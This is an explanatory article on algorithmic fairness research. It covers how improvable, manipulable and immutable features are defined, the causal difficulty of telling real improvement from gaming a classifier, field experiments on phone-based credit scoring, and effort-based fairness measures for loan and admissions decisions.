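# Improvable, manipulable and immutable features in algorithmic fairness: which attributes should count as effort

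## What are improvable, manipulable and immutable features?

In research on algorithmic fairness, improvable, manipulable and immutable features are three kinds of recorded fact about a person. Changing an improvable feature also changes the outcome that a lender or university cares about. For example, a borrower who earns more can repay more easily. A person can also change a manipulable feature, but doing so does not affect that outcome. A person cannot change an immutable feature, such as race or date of birth.

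Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, divided features into improvable, manipulable and immutable ones to design decision rules that are hard to game. Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, used the same categories in a fairness measure that compares how easily rejected people in different groups could reach acceptance. Such measures count how much people would need to change, which the technical literature calls effort, whether or not anyone tries hard in the everyday sense. The three categories are one way to decide which changes to count.

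### One loan applicant

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) describes a hypothetical person whom a lender has turned down. She has five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, no savings account and no retirement account. Each of these facts is a feature. The lender feeds them to a classifier, a rule that turns a person's features into a decision. A computer has usually fitted this rule to the records of past borrowers.

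*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) describes the two steps of a typical lending classifier. The classifier first combines an applicant's features x into a score h(x), which here estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. It then compares the score with a threshold τ, and the lender approves the loan if h(x) ≥ τ and refuses it otherwise. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.46 is refused because her score is 0.04 below it.

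The true outcome, which the classifier tries to predict, is whether an applicant would repay. A person who would repay is qualified, and a person whom the classifier approves is accepted. Real credit data show how often a person can be one without the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. It counts people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly asked for a score of 620 before offering their best rates, and at that score about 18 per cent of people defaulted on at least one account. (The risk on any single new loan was much lower, around 2 per cent.) So a lender with this cutoff accepts some people who will default, and most of the people it rejects with scores around 615 would not have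 defaulted. The lender will rarely find out that it rejected someone who would have repaid, because that person never received the loan.

A rejected applicant can also respond to the decision in ways that gain acceptance without making them qualified. In an example from Ustun and colleagues, the applicant would be approved after going from five credit cards to three, reducing their debt to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. A set of changes that a rejected person can make, and that is sufficient for acceptance, is called recourse.

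Now suppose that each credit card lowers the score by 0.03. If she closes two, her score rises from 0.46 to 0.52 and the lender approves her, but she may be no more likely to repay. Perhaps past borrowers with three cards repaid more often than those with five because people who are careful with money tend to hold fewer cards. In that case the number of cards is a proxy, meaning that it correlates with repayment without causing it, and closing two cards leaves her habits, income and debt unchanged. Paying off $2,250 of debt would also get her approved, and it seems to do more for her ability to repay, since smaller monthly payments leave more money for the new loan. However, having fewer cards might also help her repay by reducing the temptation to borrow. Finding out whether it does requires evidence about causes, which a record of who repaid does not provide by itself.

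### Two earlier ways of looking at change

Before researchers divided features into improvable, manipulable and immutable, they had two ways of thinking about people who change their features, and each covered only part of an applicant's situation.

Work on recourse classified features by whether a person *can* change them. Ustun and colleagues separate actionable features, such as income, from immutable ones, such as age. They add conditionally immutable features, which can change only from some starting points. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. They also hold that a model should not treat some changeable facts, such as being married, as actionable. Their scheme counts both closing two credit cards and paying off debt as recourse, because both are feasible. The later *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) also splits features into actionable and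 immutable ones. Fang and colleagues add dependent features to the mutable and immutable ones, and they model how a change in one feature, such as income, affects another, such as the debt ratio. These effects between features are separate from whether a change makes repayment more likely.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces gaming with the example of a school that notices a strong correlation between pupils' success and the number of books in their parents' home. If the school uses the number of books in admissions, parents who hear of it can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game with two moves. The school publishes its classifier, and each applicant then makes a best response, the change of features that serves them best given the classifier and the cost of each change. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as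 −1, so a rejected applicant gains 2 by becoming accepted, and changes features only when the least costly way to do so costs less than 2.

In this game, the school aims to classify applicants correctly according to the features they had before they changed them. The model therefore treats a pupil who spent the year studying and a pupil whose parents bought books alike, with both changes counted as noise for the school to filter out. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, describes later models that drop this assumption and let the true outcome change along with the features.

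### The three kinds in Chen, Wang and Liu

Chen and colleagues (Yang Liu is also an author of the recourse paper) split the changeable features in two. Their definitions run as follows.

- *Improvable* features are those a person can alter in a way that raises or lowers the true outcome. Their example is education level, which a person can increase and so become more likely to repay.
- *Manipulable* features are those a person can alter without changing the true outcome. Their example is social media presence, which a classifier might use as a proxy for influence.
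- *Immutable* features are those a person cannot alter, such as race and age.

Improvable and manipulable features together make up the actionable features. *Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents*, a 2023 journal paper, defines an improving best response, in which a person changes only improvable features, and a manipulating best response, in which a person changes only manipulable features. Real people can mix the two. The goal is a classifier under which this mixed response is close to pure improvement.

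The paper notes that changing a manipulable feature is undesirable, but the feature itself may still be useful for prediction. The number of books in a pupil's home is a fairly good predictor of the pupil's prospects as long as nobody buys books to impress the school. "Manipulable" therefore describes what happens when a person intervenes on a feature, not how well the feature predicts when people leave it alone.

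Second, the authors treat features that people can alter with unknown effect as manipulable. The class therefore includes both features whose change is known to do nothing and features for which the effect of a change is unknown. This is a cautious default for a lender worried about gaming, since mistaking a change that does nothing for an improvement leads to bad loans.

The paper gives no procedure for sorting features into these categories. It takes the labels as given and refers the question to research on causal inference. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects to fixing labels in advance because doing so requires domain knowledge that is often unavailable.

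### The same kinds in a fairness measure

Guldogan and colleagues sort features into three categories, rewording definitions they credit to Chen and colleagues. Improvable features are ones that a person can improve and that directly affect the outcome, such as salary in lending or grade average in school admissions. Manipulable features are ones that a person can alter but that are "not directly related to the outcome", such as marital status in admissions or communication type in lending (presumably the channel through which the bank reaches the customer). Immutable features include race, age and date of birth, as well as group membership if the classifier uses it. Guldogan and colleagues do not count a change in a manipulable feature as effort, because it does not affect whether the person is truly qualified.

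The new wording is looser than the old, because a feature can be closely related to an outcome and have no effect on it, as the books in the attic show. It seems best to read "not directly related" as a claim about effect, since the reason given for leaving these changes out is about effect, as it is in Chen and colleagues. If the phrase meant "uncorrelated", the class would hardly be worth naming, since a classifier fitted to enough data would give such a feature almost no weight and nobody would gain by manipulating it. The word "directly" is also a problem. Chen and colleagues list education as improvable, but it probably helps people repay mostly through better-paid work. Strictly requiring a direct effect would count salary as improvable but exclude education, which can hardly be the intention.

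Guldogan and colleagues give no rule for features whose effect is unknown. The cautious default of classifying them as manipulable protects a lender from gaming, but in a fairness measure it may understate what people can do to improve their prospects. If the members of one group mostly improve theirs through changes that no one has studied, the measure gives them no credit for those changes, and the group appears to have fewer ways to improve than it really has.

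The two papers also disagree about marital status. Guldogan and colleagues call it manipulable in admissions, while Chen and colleagues, in the credit data they use for their experiments, list being married or single among the features that do not change. The difference in tasks could be part of the explanation, since a feature such as salary can affect a lending outcome without affecting an admissions outcome. But whether a person can marry or divorce does not depend on the task.

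Guldogan and colleagues use "qualified" in two senses. In their formal definition, a person is "qualified" when the score is 0.5 or more and "unqualified" when it is below 0.5, so the terms mean accepted and rejected. But when they explain why manipulation is not effort, they refer to a person's true qualification, which has to mean something other than the score. Otherwise, the applicant who went from 0.46 to 0.52 by closing two cards would have become truly qualified, and no feature would count as manipulable.

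### Why fairness needs the sorting

The best-known group measures of fairness use none of this. Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. With Ŷ = 1 for acceptance and A for the group, this means Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Hardt, Price and Srebro object that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between groups. They propose equal opportunity instead, which applies the same requirement only to people who would repay. With Y = 1 for repayment, this means Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). A stricter version, equalized odds, adds the same condition for people who would default, so that both kinds of error are equally common in every group. In the 2003 credit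 data, a single cutoff for everyone violated equal opportunity, because among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to meet the cutoff than white or Asian people.

These measures use only each person's group, the decision and the true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro deliberately left out the features because judging them requires interpretation or causal assumptions, which they wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that this limits the measures, and they construct two cases to show how. In one, the best score relies on group membership or a proxy for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it relies on wealth, which itself affects repayment. The statistics are identical in both cases, so no measure of this type can distinguish them.

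Fairness criteria that ignore features also ignore what rejected people must do to be accepted. Guldogan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that accepts three loan applicants from each of two groups of six. Demographic parity holds exactly, yet the rejected members of one group are much further from the decision boundary than those of the other. In an example from Fang and colleagues, two rejected applicants are otherwise similar, but one needs $200 more income to be approved and the other needs $400. They call it masked inequality when one group regularly needs the larger increase. In mortgage data, they found that rejected women faced greater effort than rejected men, even under models that met the standard fairness criteria.

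Anyone measuring this distance has to decide which changes count, and the choice can greatly affect the result. If closing credit cards counts, the applicant with five cards might need only two phone calls to be accepted, but if only paying down the debt counts, she would need to pay off $2,250.

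## How can one tell whether a change improves the person or only the score?

Whether closing two credit cards makes the loan applicant a safer borrower is a question about cause and effect. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement by the effect a change has on the true outcome. It proves that anyone with a reliable method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could use that method to work out which variables cause which.

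### Improvement as an effect

Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants and gives credit for contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this contribute more, but the extra contributions make them better engineers only if contributing builds skill. It may be instead that people who are already skilled tend to contribute. The company's records would show that contributors are better engineers on average in either case, so that pattern alone can't settle which explanation is right.

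Miller and colleagues express this with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equation calculates the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term for everything left out. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a chosen value, such as 50 contributions a year, and leaves the others unchanged. This changes the variables that contributions affect, but not the causes of contributions.

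Now suppose the company publishes a classifier f, and each applicant makes a best response to it. For an applicant who started with features x, improvement depends on a counterfactual: what would her true outcome Y have been if she had changed her features in this way, given that they were x to begin with? Averaged over everyone, the improvement that f encourages is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

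Miller and colleagues say a classifier encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and encourages gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a classifier can pass this test while many people game it. A classifier that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming, which is an odd use of the word. The paper also defines improvement for people with given features x, which is closer to what a fairness measure needs, since such a measure looks at what each rejected person could do.

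Intuition does not reliably predict these effects. Miller and colleagues cite evidence from 2016 that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, although one might expect it to.

### Why encouraging improvement takes causal knowledge

Imagine a procedure that always solves what the paper calls the good incentives problem. It takes in the joint distribution of features and outcomes, along with the cost of each possible change. It returns a classifier with I(f) > 0, or reports failure if there is none. The proof uses this procedure to find the direction of causal arrows. It starts from a graph that shows which variables have a direct causal link but not which way each link runs. For the link between contributions and skill, the steps are:

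1. Treat skill as the outcome to improve.
2. Make changes to contributions free, and make every other change cost more than any score could be worth. People will then respond to a classifier only by changing their contributions.
3. Run the procedure. If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, so the procedure must return a classifier. If skill causes contributions, no change in contributions can affect skill, so the procedure must report failure.

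The procedure's answer shows which way the causal arrow points, so running it once per link orients the whole graph. But observational data alone generally can't orient a causal graph. When both explanations of how contributions and skill are related fit the company's records equally well, the procedure receives the same input in both cases but would have to give different answers. No procedure can therefore always succeed with these inputs.

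The proof assumes that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. Real data often violate both assumptions. Missed payments, for example, can create a loop by adding to debt, which leads to more missed payments. Allowing for such cases does not make a general procedure easier to find, because it would also have to work for the simpler graphs that the proof covers.

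The proof also assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a large class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails, for example, when Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero. X then affects how widely Y varies, but no change to X raises Y on average.

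Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se". Experiments and background knowledge can still settle causal questions, and a lender who knows that one feature affects repayment can reward that feature without knowing the rest of the causal graph. The theorem rules out getting this knowledge from the records alone.

Some models instead try to capture the distinction in the cost of change. They assume that changes cost more the more they improve a person's qualifications, and that changes which don't improve them cost nothing. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function also requires finding the direction of causation. If the outcome is a weighted sum of some of the features plus noise, someone who had the cost function could identify which features are causes by checking the cost of raising and lowering each one. This matters for fairness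 measures because they measure effort by cost.

### Are the usual improvable features causes?

Income passes the causal test fairly easily. If someone gets a raise and nothing else in her life changes, she has more money to repay a loan. But the classifier uses the income reported on the application form, and an applicant can overstate that figure without earning any more.

A grade average does worse. Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters an A for a student who earned a B. The student's record improves, but she knows no more than before and will probably do no better in later courses. Knowledge causes both the grade and the later success, so the grade is a proxy. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) likewise describes test scores as a stand-in for learning that nobody can observe directly. A high grade may have an effect of its own,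 for example by winning the student a scholarship, but this is presumably not why universities ask for grades. Yet Guldogan and colleagues list both grade average and salary as improvable.

The same doubt arises about training courses. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, discuss car insurers that charge less to people who have completed a driving course. The course may teach people to drive more safely, or it may be that only careful drivers sign up and the course would do nothing for a reckless one. The insurer's record of who completed the course is the same in both cases.

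Applied strictly, the causal test therefore turns many "improvable" features into proxies. Very few improvable features would remain in admissions, since grades, test scores and references are all mostly signs of something else. But calling them all manipulable also seems wrong, because many students raise their grades by learning more.

Miller and colleagues give a small example of how rewarding a proxy can lead to improvement. Skill is practice plus noise, and the test score is skill plus noise. The classifier uses only the test score, and changing the score directly does not change skill. If raising practice by a and the score by b costs ½(a² + b²), each person's best response is to raise the score by 1 and leave practice alone, so skill does not change. If the cost is instead ½(2a² − 2ab + b²), making both changes together costs less than making them separately. The best response is then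 to raise practice by 1 and the score by 2, which raises skill by 1. The two cases have the same classifier and causal graph, and differ only in the least costly way to raise the score.

### Studying or cheating

Kleinberg and Raghavan built a model around this choice of routes. A student has a budget of B hours to divide among several actions and spends x_j hours on action j. The teacher cannot observe these hours. She observes only features, such as marks, which depend on the hours through

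F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j).

Here α_ji is how much an hour of action j contributes to feature i. The function f_i turns the total into a mark. It always increases, but each further unit of work adds no more than the one before. The teacher combines the marks into a final grade by a rule that never lowers the grade when a mark rises. The student knows the rule and divides her hours among the actions to get the best grade. She always uses her whole budget, since time has no other use in the model.

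In their main example there is a test and some homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Let s_T and s_W be what an hour of studying contributes to the test and the homework, c_T what an hour of cheating contributes to the test, and c_W what an hour of copying contributes to the homework. The teacher can get the student to spend all her time studying if and only if

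s_T/c_T + s_W/c_W ≥ 1.

If the student studies one hour less, she needs s_T/c_T hours of cheating to keep her test mark and s_W/c_W hours of copying to keep her homework mark. If these add up to less than an hour, she can use the time left over to raise her marks further. So she will not study at all, whatever weights the teacher gives to the test and the homework.

Suppose an hour of studying contributes 2 units to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating contributes 3 to the test mark alone and an hour of copying contributes 3 to the homework mark alone. Each shortcut is the quickest way to raise its own mark, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying, so the teacher can make studying worthwhile. If marks rise in proportion to these contributions and the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying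 adds 2 to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. If only the test counts, cheating adds 3 and studying adds 2, so the student cheats. Studying is the best choice as long as neither the test nor the homework counts for more than two-thirds of the grade. If the shortcuts contributed 5 an hour, matching an hour of studying would take 48 minutes, and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

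The general result covers any number of actions and features. For each action, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate the least total effort, spent on any mix of actions, that would make every feature at least as high as one unit of this action does. If that is less than one unit, nobody will choose the action under any rule that rewards higher features. If it is exactly one, some weighted sum of the features will lead people to put their whole effort budget into the action. A more complicated scoring rule therefore cannot succeed where every weighted sum fails. The size of the budget and the shape of the functions f_i affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

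The model assumes that the teacher knows how much each action contributes to each mark. It also assumes that she has already decided studying is the good action, since the model has no true outcome to check this against. Miller and colleagues point out that knowing which kinds of effort lead to improvement is itself causal knowledge. The model also has only one kind of student. If poor teaching meant that an hour of studying contributed only 1 to each mark for some students, while the shortcuts still contributed 3, those students could replace that hour with 40 minutes of shortcuts. No grading rule would then get them to study, even one that worked well for their better-taught classmates.

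### Sorting features or sorting actions

In the classroom example, the test score behaves like an improvable feature when homework counts equally, because students raise it by studying, and like a manipulable feature when only the test counts, because they cheat. Stricter supervision could have the same effect as changing the weights. If it cut what an hour of cheating adds to the score from 3 to 1, students would study even for a grade based on the test alone, although the test and what it measures would be the same. So whether a feature is improvable can depend on the classifier, on the alternatives open to people and on who is responding.

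Sorting actions would be more accurate, but a classifier usually has only features to work with. Chen and colleagues give each feature one fixed label and assume that changing an improvable feature never makes a manipulable one easier or harder to change. This assumption excludes cases like practice and test scores, where rewarding the score led to improvement only because the two changes were easier to make together. If people can raise a score by either studying or cheating, a fairness measure that uses fixed labels must count both as improvement or count neither.

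Later models add some of the missing structure. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) divides variables into causal, non-causal and unobserved ones, so it can include something like knowledge that matters but is not in the record. Its learning algorithm has to account for how people change their features in response to the classifier and how those changes affect the true outcome. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) places the features on a causal graph and looks for classifiers that lead people to direct their effort where the designer wants it. Such classifiers can be hard to compute even when people know both the classifier and the graph. The paper also studies people who know these only in part, as most loan applicants probably do. An applicant who wrongly believes that a course will help her repay may choose it over a change that would actually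 help.

### Learning from how people respond

If past records cannot show what a change does, an institution can publish a rule and see what happens. Shavit and colleagues develop this idea for decisions on a continuous scale, such as insurance prices. In their model, a person's actions a change her features from x to x + Ma, where the matrix M describes how much each action changes each feature. For example, buying a new car could raise both the car's safety rating and the amount the insurer would pay after an accident. The true outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, where each weight is the causal effect of one feature. The decision-maker does not know the weights or the matrix, and some features may be hidden.

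To find the rule that leads to the best outcomes, the decision-maker publishes a set of rules that each reward a single visible feature. It can try them all at once on separate groups of people, then observe each group's outcomes and combine the results. This works because in the model the average outcome changes in proportion to the reward on each feature. Each rule is in effect an experiment, so Miller and colleagues' result about observational data does not apply.

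This experiment measures the effect of *rewarding* a feature, which can differ from the effect of the feature itself. A university that rewarded grades might find that students learned more and did better later, even though the grade is only a proxy. The effect of the reward may be more useful for deciding whether a feature should count as improvable, because it reflects how people actually go about improving the feature. Estimating the causal effect of each feature is harder, and Shavit and colleagues' method requires every cause of the outcome to be visible. If knowledge is hidden, an ordinary regression attributes its effect to the visible features correlated with it, and people can then change those features without learning anything.

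In *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod and colleagues, 2020), as Shavit and colleagues describe it, the decision-maker fits a new least-squares regression to each new batch of people and eventually recovers the true causal weights. People's responses can help because they separate features that used to vary together. If borrowers with many cards nearly always had large debts, the old data would give little evidence about which of the two matters. Once some people close cards without paying off debt, the lender can begin to tell the two effects apart.

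*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses changes in the published rule as an instrument, meaning something that shifts people's features but affects the outcome only through them. This condition is easy to violate. For example, the paper notes that the rule is not a valid instrument in the model of Shavit and colleagues, where a new rule can also lead people to change hidden causes of the outcome.

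All of these methods require observing the outcome after people respond. An insurer can do this because every customer gets a price and then either has accidents or does not. A lender learns about repayment only from people it accepts, and often has to wait a year or two. To find out which changes are useless, it would also have to publish rules that might reward them, and applicants would waste effort on those changes.

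*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that the observed relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. If so, closing two cards would make the applicant as likely to repay as people with otherwise similar records who always had three, but the lender does not know whether this is true. The paper also assumes that higher values of a feature never make the outcome worse, and says this is most justified where features are skills or real credentials "rather than mere signals". Distinguishing skills and credentials from signals requires the same domain knowledge that the paper tries to do without.

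### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The best field evidence on how people change their features comes from Kenya, where many lenders base credit scores on phone use. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed a smartphone app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of their behaviour, such as calls, texts and battery use. Financial regulations barred the researchers from making real loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

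In some weeks participants were paid regardless of what they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. A few offers were penalties. The researchers then estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. In their model, changing a behaviour by a units costs ½ca², so someone who earns β for each unit will do β/c more of it. The last column of the table shows β/c for a payment of one cent per unit.

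| Behaviour | Estimated cost c (US cents per unit squared) | Extra units a week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | about 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | about 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | about 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | about 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | about 0.2 |

Texts are cheap, and people can easily send more of them. Calls cost more, and incoming calls depend on other people. The individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison of behaviour, the estimated effect of a one-cent payment was 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. But the researchers could firmly rule out that people did not respond to the payments at all.

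The online appendix that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) published for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an estimated cost for changing each behaviour they paid for. The highest, for the share of time a person spends near the research office, is above 184 billion. This figure is better read as a sign of no measurable response than as a literal cost, because the estimation method pushes costs upwards when there is little evidence that people can change a behaviour. The units also differ between behaviours, so the cost of one more text is not directly comparable with that of one more second in the average call. Still, the results suggest that features differ in how changeable they are, which a simple division into changeable and immutable hides.

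The same change was also easier for some people than for others. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills found it 9 per cent easier on average than those who did not. A fairness measure that assumes a feature is equally easy for everyone to change would miss these differences. The difficulty is also hard to guess. When the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and local research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond, the difficulty implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty estimated from the experiment.

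In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. Only some participants saw the formula. Among them, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39 per cent among the others. Showing people the formula increased the prediction error of standard rules by 23 per cent, but the increase was only 9.3 per cent when the researchers also switched to rules that accounted for how hard manipulation was. The responses suggest that an institution hoping to learn from people's reactions would have to tell them the rule.

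None of this shows which behaviours are improvable. The app tried to predict traits such as income and intelligence, which the experiment treated as fixed, and sending more texts does not make anyone a high earner. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains that its model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome. But real borrowers can also change behaviours that affect whether they repay. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting to qualify for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Someone who saves to raise her credit limit wants to influence the score, but the savings could also help her repay if she loses her job. To find out whether savings have this effect, researchers would have to pay randomly chosen borrowers to save more, lend to them, and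 see who repays.

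## Which features are fixed, and which should no one be asked to change?

A loan applicant might save more if someone paid her to, but no payment would undo a default from six years ago. The default and her date of birth are both immutable, but for different reasons. Some features that people could change, such as religion, raise the question of whether anyone should expect them to.

### Why a person cannot change a feature

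An applicant's date of birth never changes. Her age only increases, so *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) calls it conditionally immutable. If a classifier favours older applicants, a 22-year-old can gain acceptance by waiting, which takes no effort in the everyday sense, though going years without a loan is still a burden. A 60-year-old can do nothing about her age if the classifier favours younger applicants. Gaining a doctorate is also a one-way change, but it takes years of study.

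A past default is different again, because the borrower might once have avoided it. Her own choices may have led to it, or she may have lost her job, but either way she can't undo it now. Heidari and colleagues use records of 649 Portuguese pupils and list past class failures among the fixed features, along with age, sex and the parents' education and jobs. A pupil can't change a parent's job, although the parent can.

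Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, treat past records less strictly. In their model of real credit data, borrowers cannot directly change how many times they have paid late, but that number can change when another feature, such as income, changes. This makes sense for a count of recent late payments, since old ones eventually drop out of it, but less sense for a single old default, which a higher income today does not remove.

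A feature that most people can change may be fixed for a particular person. Income is a standard example of an improvable feature, but someone who looks after a disabled parent all day may have no way to earn more.

### Giving impossible changes infinite effort

Heidari and colleagues build the effort of a whole set of changes from the effort of each one. In the version they use, moving from features x to features x′ takes

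E(x, x′) = c + (1/K) Σ_k ε_k(x_k, x′_k),

where K is the number of features, ε_k is the effort of changing feature k, and c is the least effort that any change requires. If a change is impossible, they set ε_k = ∞. The total is then infinite however easy the other changes are, so no effort budget covers it. Because the rule applies to pairs of values, it can handle age: going from 30 to 25 takes infinite effort, while going from 30 to 35 does not.

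One of their measures compares the average effort that each group needs to reach a given reward. If even one person in a group could reach it only by becoming younger, the group's average is infinite, and if both groups include such a person, the comparison is meaningless. Equal improvability avoids this problem because it measures the share of rejected people who can reach acceptance within a budget, so a person with no route counts as unable to reach it.

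The rule was also hard to apply to so few pupils. Heidari and colleagues assume that people improve by copying someone in the data who got a better result. A pupil can copy only people who share all of her fixed features, so some would have had nobody to copy. For their main experiments, the researchers therefore dropped every fixed feature except gender.

### How a fixed feature adds to the effort

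A feature that doesn't count as effort can still affect how much effort a person needs. Suppose a lender's score starts at 0.30, rises by 0.05 for each $10,000 of income and falls by 0.10 for a past default. The threshold is 0.50. Two applicants each earn $30,000, and only the second has defaulted. To reach the threshold, the first must earn $10,000 more and the second $30,000 more.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
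|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income of $30,000 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Past default | 0 | −0.10 |
| Score | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Gap to the threshold | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Extra income needed | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The second applicant can't remove the default, so she has to make up for it with $20,000 of extra income, because the default has a weight of 0.10 and each $10,000 of income has a weight of 0.05. If the effort budget allows a rise of $20,000, the first applicant can get accepted and the second cannot. If past defaults are more common in one group, more of its rejected members will be unable to get accepted within the budget, even though the measure never counts a default as something to change. This gap alone does not show that the lender is wrong to use the default, since people who have defaulted before may be more likely to do so again.

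The amount also depends on the weight of the changeable feature. If each $10,000 of income added only 0.025 to the score, making up for the default would take $40,000 more income. Heidari and colleagues try to show this effect with two models that predict pupils' final grades out of 20. The first uses only changeable features, and the second also uses fixed ones. Their average errors are similar, at 2.03 and 2.05. The researchers then calculate the most that boys and girls could gain on average by changing their features, after subtracting the effort. The difference between boys and girls is 0.043 under the first model and 0.532 under the second. They attribute the larger difference to study time, which has only about a quarter of the weight in the second model (0.41 instead of 1.60), so a pupil gains less by studying.

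This comparison is weaker than it looks. The second model also had a much heavier penalty on large weights (a setting of 200 instead of 0.1), which would shrink the weight on study time even without any fixed features. A lower weight on study time for everyone also doesn't by itself explain why the gap between boys and girls grows.

### When a feature is fixed for one person

A fixed label such as "income is improvable" is wrong for some people, such as a carer who cannot earn more. Budde and colleagues give each person their own list of changeable features, drawn from those that people in general can change. They then look for the recourse that requires the least effort, using only the features on that list. The resulting profile must also be plausible, meaning at least as likely as the person's current one, given the data.

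The researchers test this on artificial loan data with seven features, four of which people can generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They choose at random which features each person can change. One method uses the true causal equations to search the possible changes, and recommends only plausible profiles. The other is a neural network, which is faster and is optimized for plausibility but can still recommend implausible profiles.

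| Features each person can change | Search: people with a route to acceptance | Network: people with a route to acceptance | Network: people with a plausible new profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With one changeable feature, most people have no realistic route. Yet the average cost of the routes the search found rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. The average excludes people without a route, so reporting it alone would miss most of the harm.

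Asking people how hard each change would be is not enough to fix this. In another test, people ranked the four features by difficulty without ruling any out. The search then found routes for 95.9 per cent of them, but for 39 to 49 per cent the route included a change they had ranked among the hardest, with the share depending on how steeply the search's penalty rose with difficulty. If some of those changes are impossible, the 95.9 per cent figure is too high.

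The fairness case study uses the same loan data. Each person can change only two features. Under the "privileged" profile, people are likely to be able to change their income and savings. Under the "non-privileged" profile, they are more likely to be able to change the amount and duration of the loan. The researchers also gave everyone a race at random, with no effect on income, repayment or any other feature. They compared four scenarios:

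- Everyone can change all four features.
- People receive one of the two profiles at random.
- 90 per cent of white people and 5 per cent of non-white people receive the privileged profile.
- The quarter of people with the highest incomes receive the privileged profile.

In the first scenario, women needed harder changes than men and ended up with less plausible profiles. Both gaps widened when the profiles were random, and widened further when the profiles depended on income, which is correlated with gender in these data. When the profiles depended on race, non-white people needed harder changes and ended up with less plausible profiles than white people, and non-white women fared worst.

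Budde and colleagues invented the profiles, so the results don't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers. The racial gap follows almost directly from the set-up, since race determined which options people were likely to have. But a measure based on the assumption that everyone could change the same features would have shown no effect of race. Measured cost may understate the difference, because a person who is approved by asking for a smaller loan also gets less money.

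The researchers propose asking applicants what they can change. They expect honest answers, since someone who lies gets advice that doesn't suit them. But they note that people would have a reason to exaggerate their limits if governments or others offered help to those with few options.

### Features that people could change but should not have to

People can change their religion, marital status or name, so these features are not immutable. Heidari and colleagues use marital status as an example of a feature that takes an ordinary, finite amount of effort to change, and their simulations assign the same effort to every switch between categories. If a lender's classifier favoured married applicants, a single woman could be rated as close to acceptance under such a measure because she could marry.

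Kaul (2018), in *Margins and opportunity*, tries to exclude unreasonable changes. Kaul argues that a woman's "opportunity" to change her gender is hollow if a classifier is biased towards men. Kaul therefore measures effort only in the direction from a group's average unsuccessful member to its average successful member. This excludes changing gender but not marrying. In Kaul's income data, a classifier based on the average of these directions for women and men relies heavily on whether someone is a wife, so women's "genuine opportunity" seems to consist partly of getting married.

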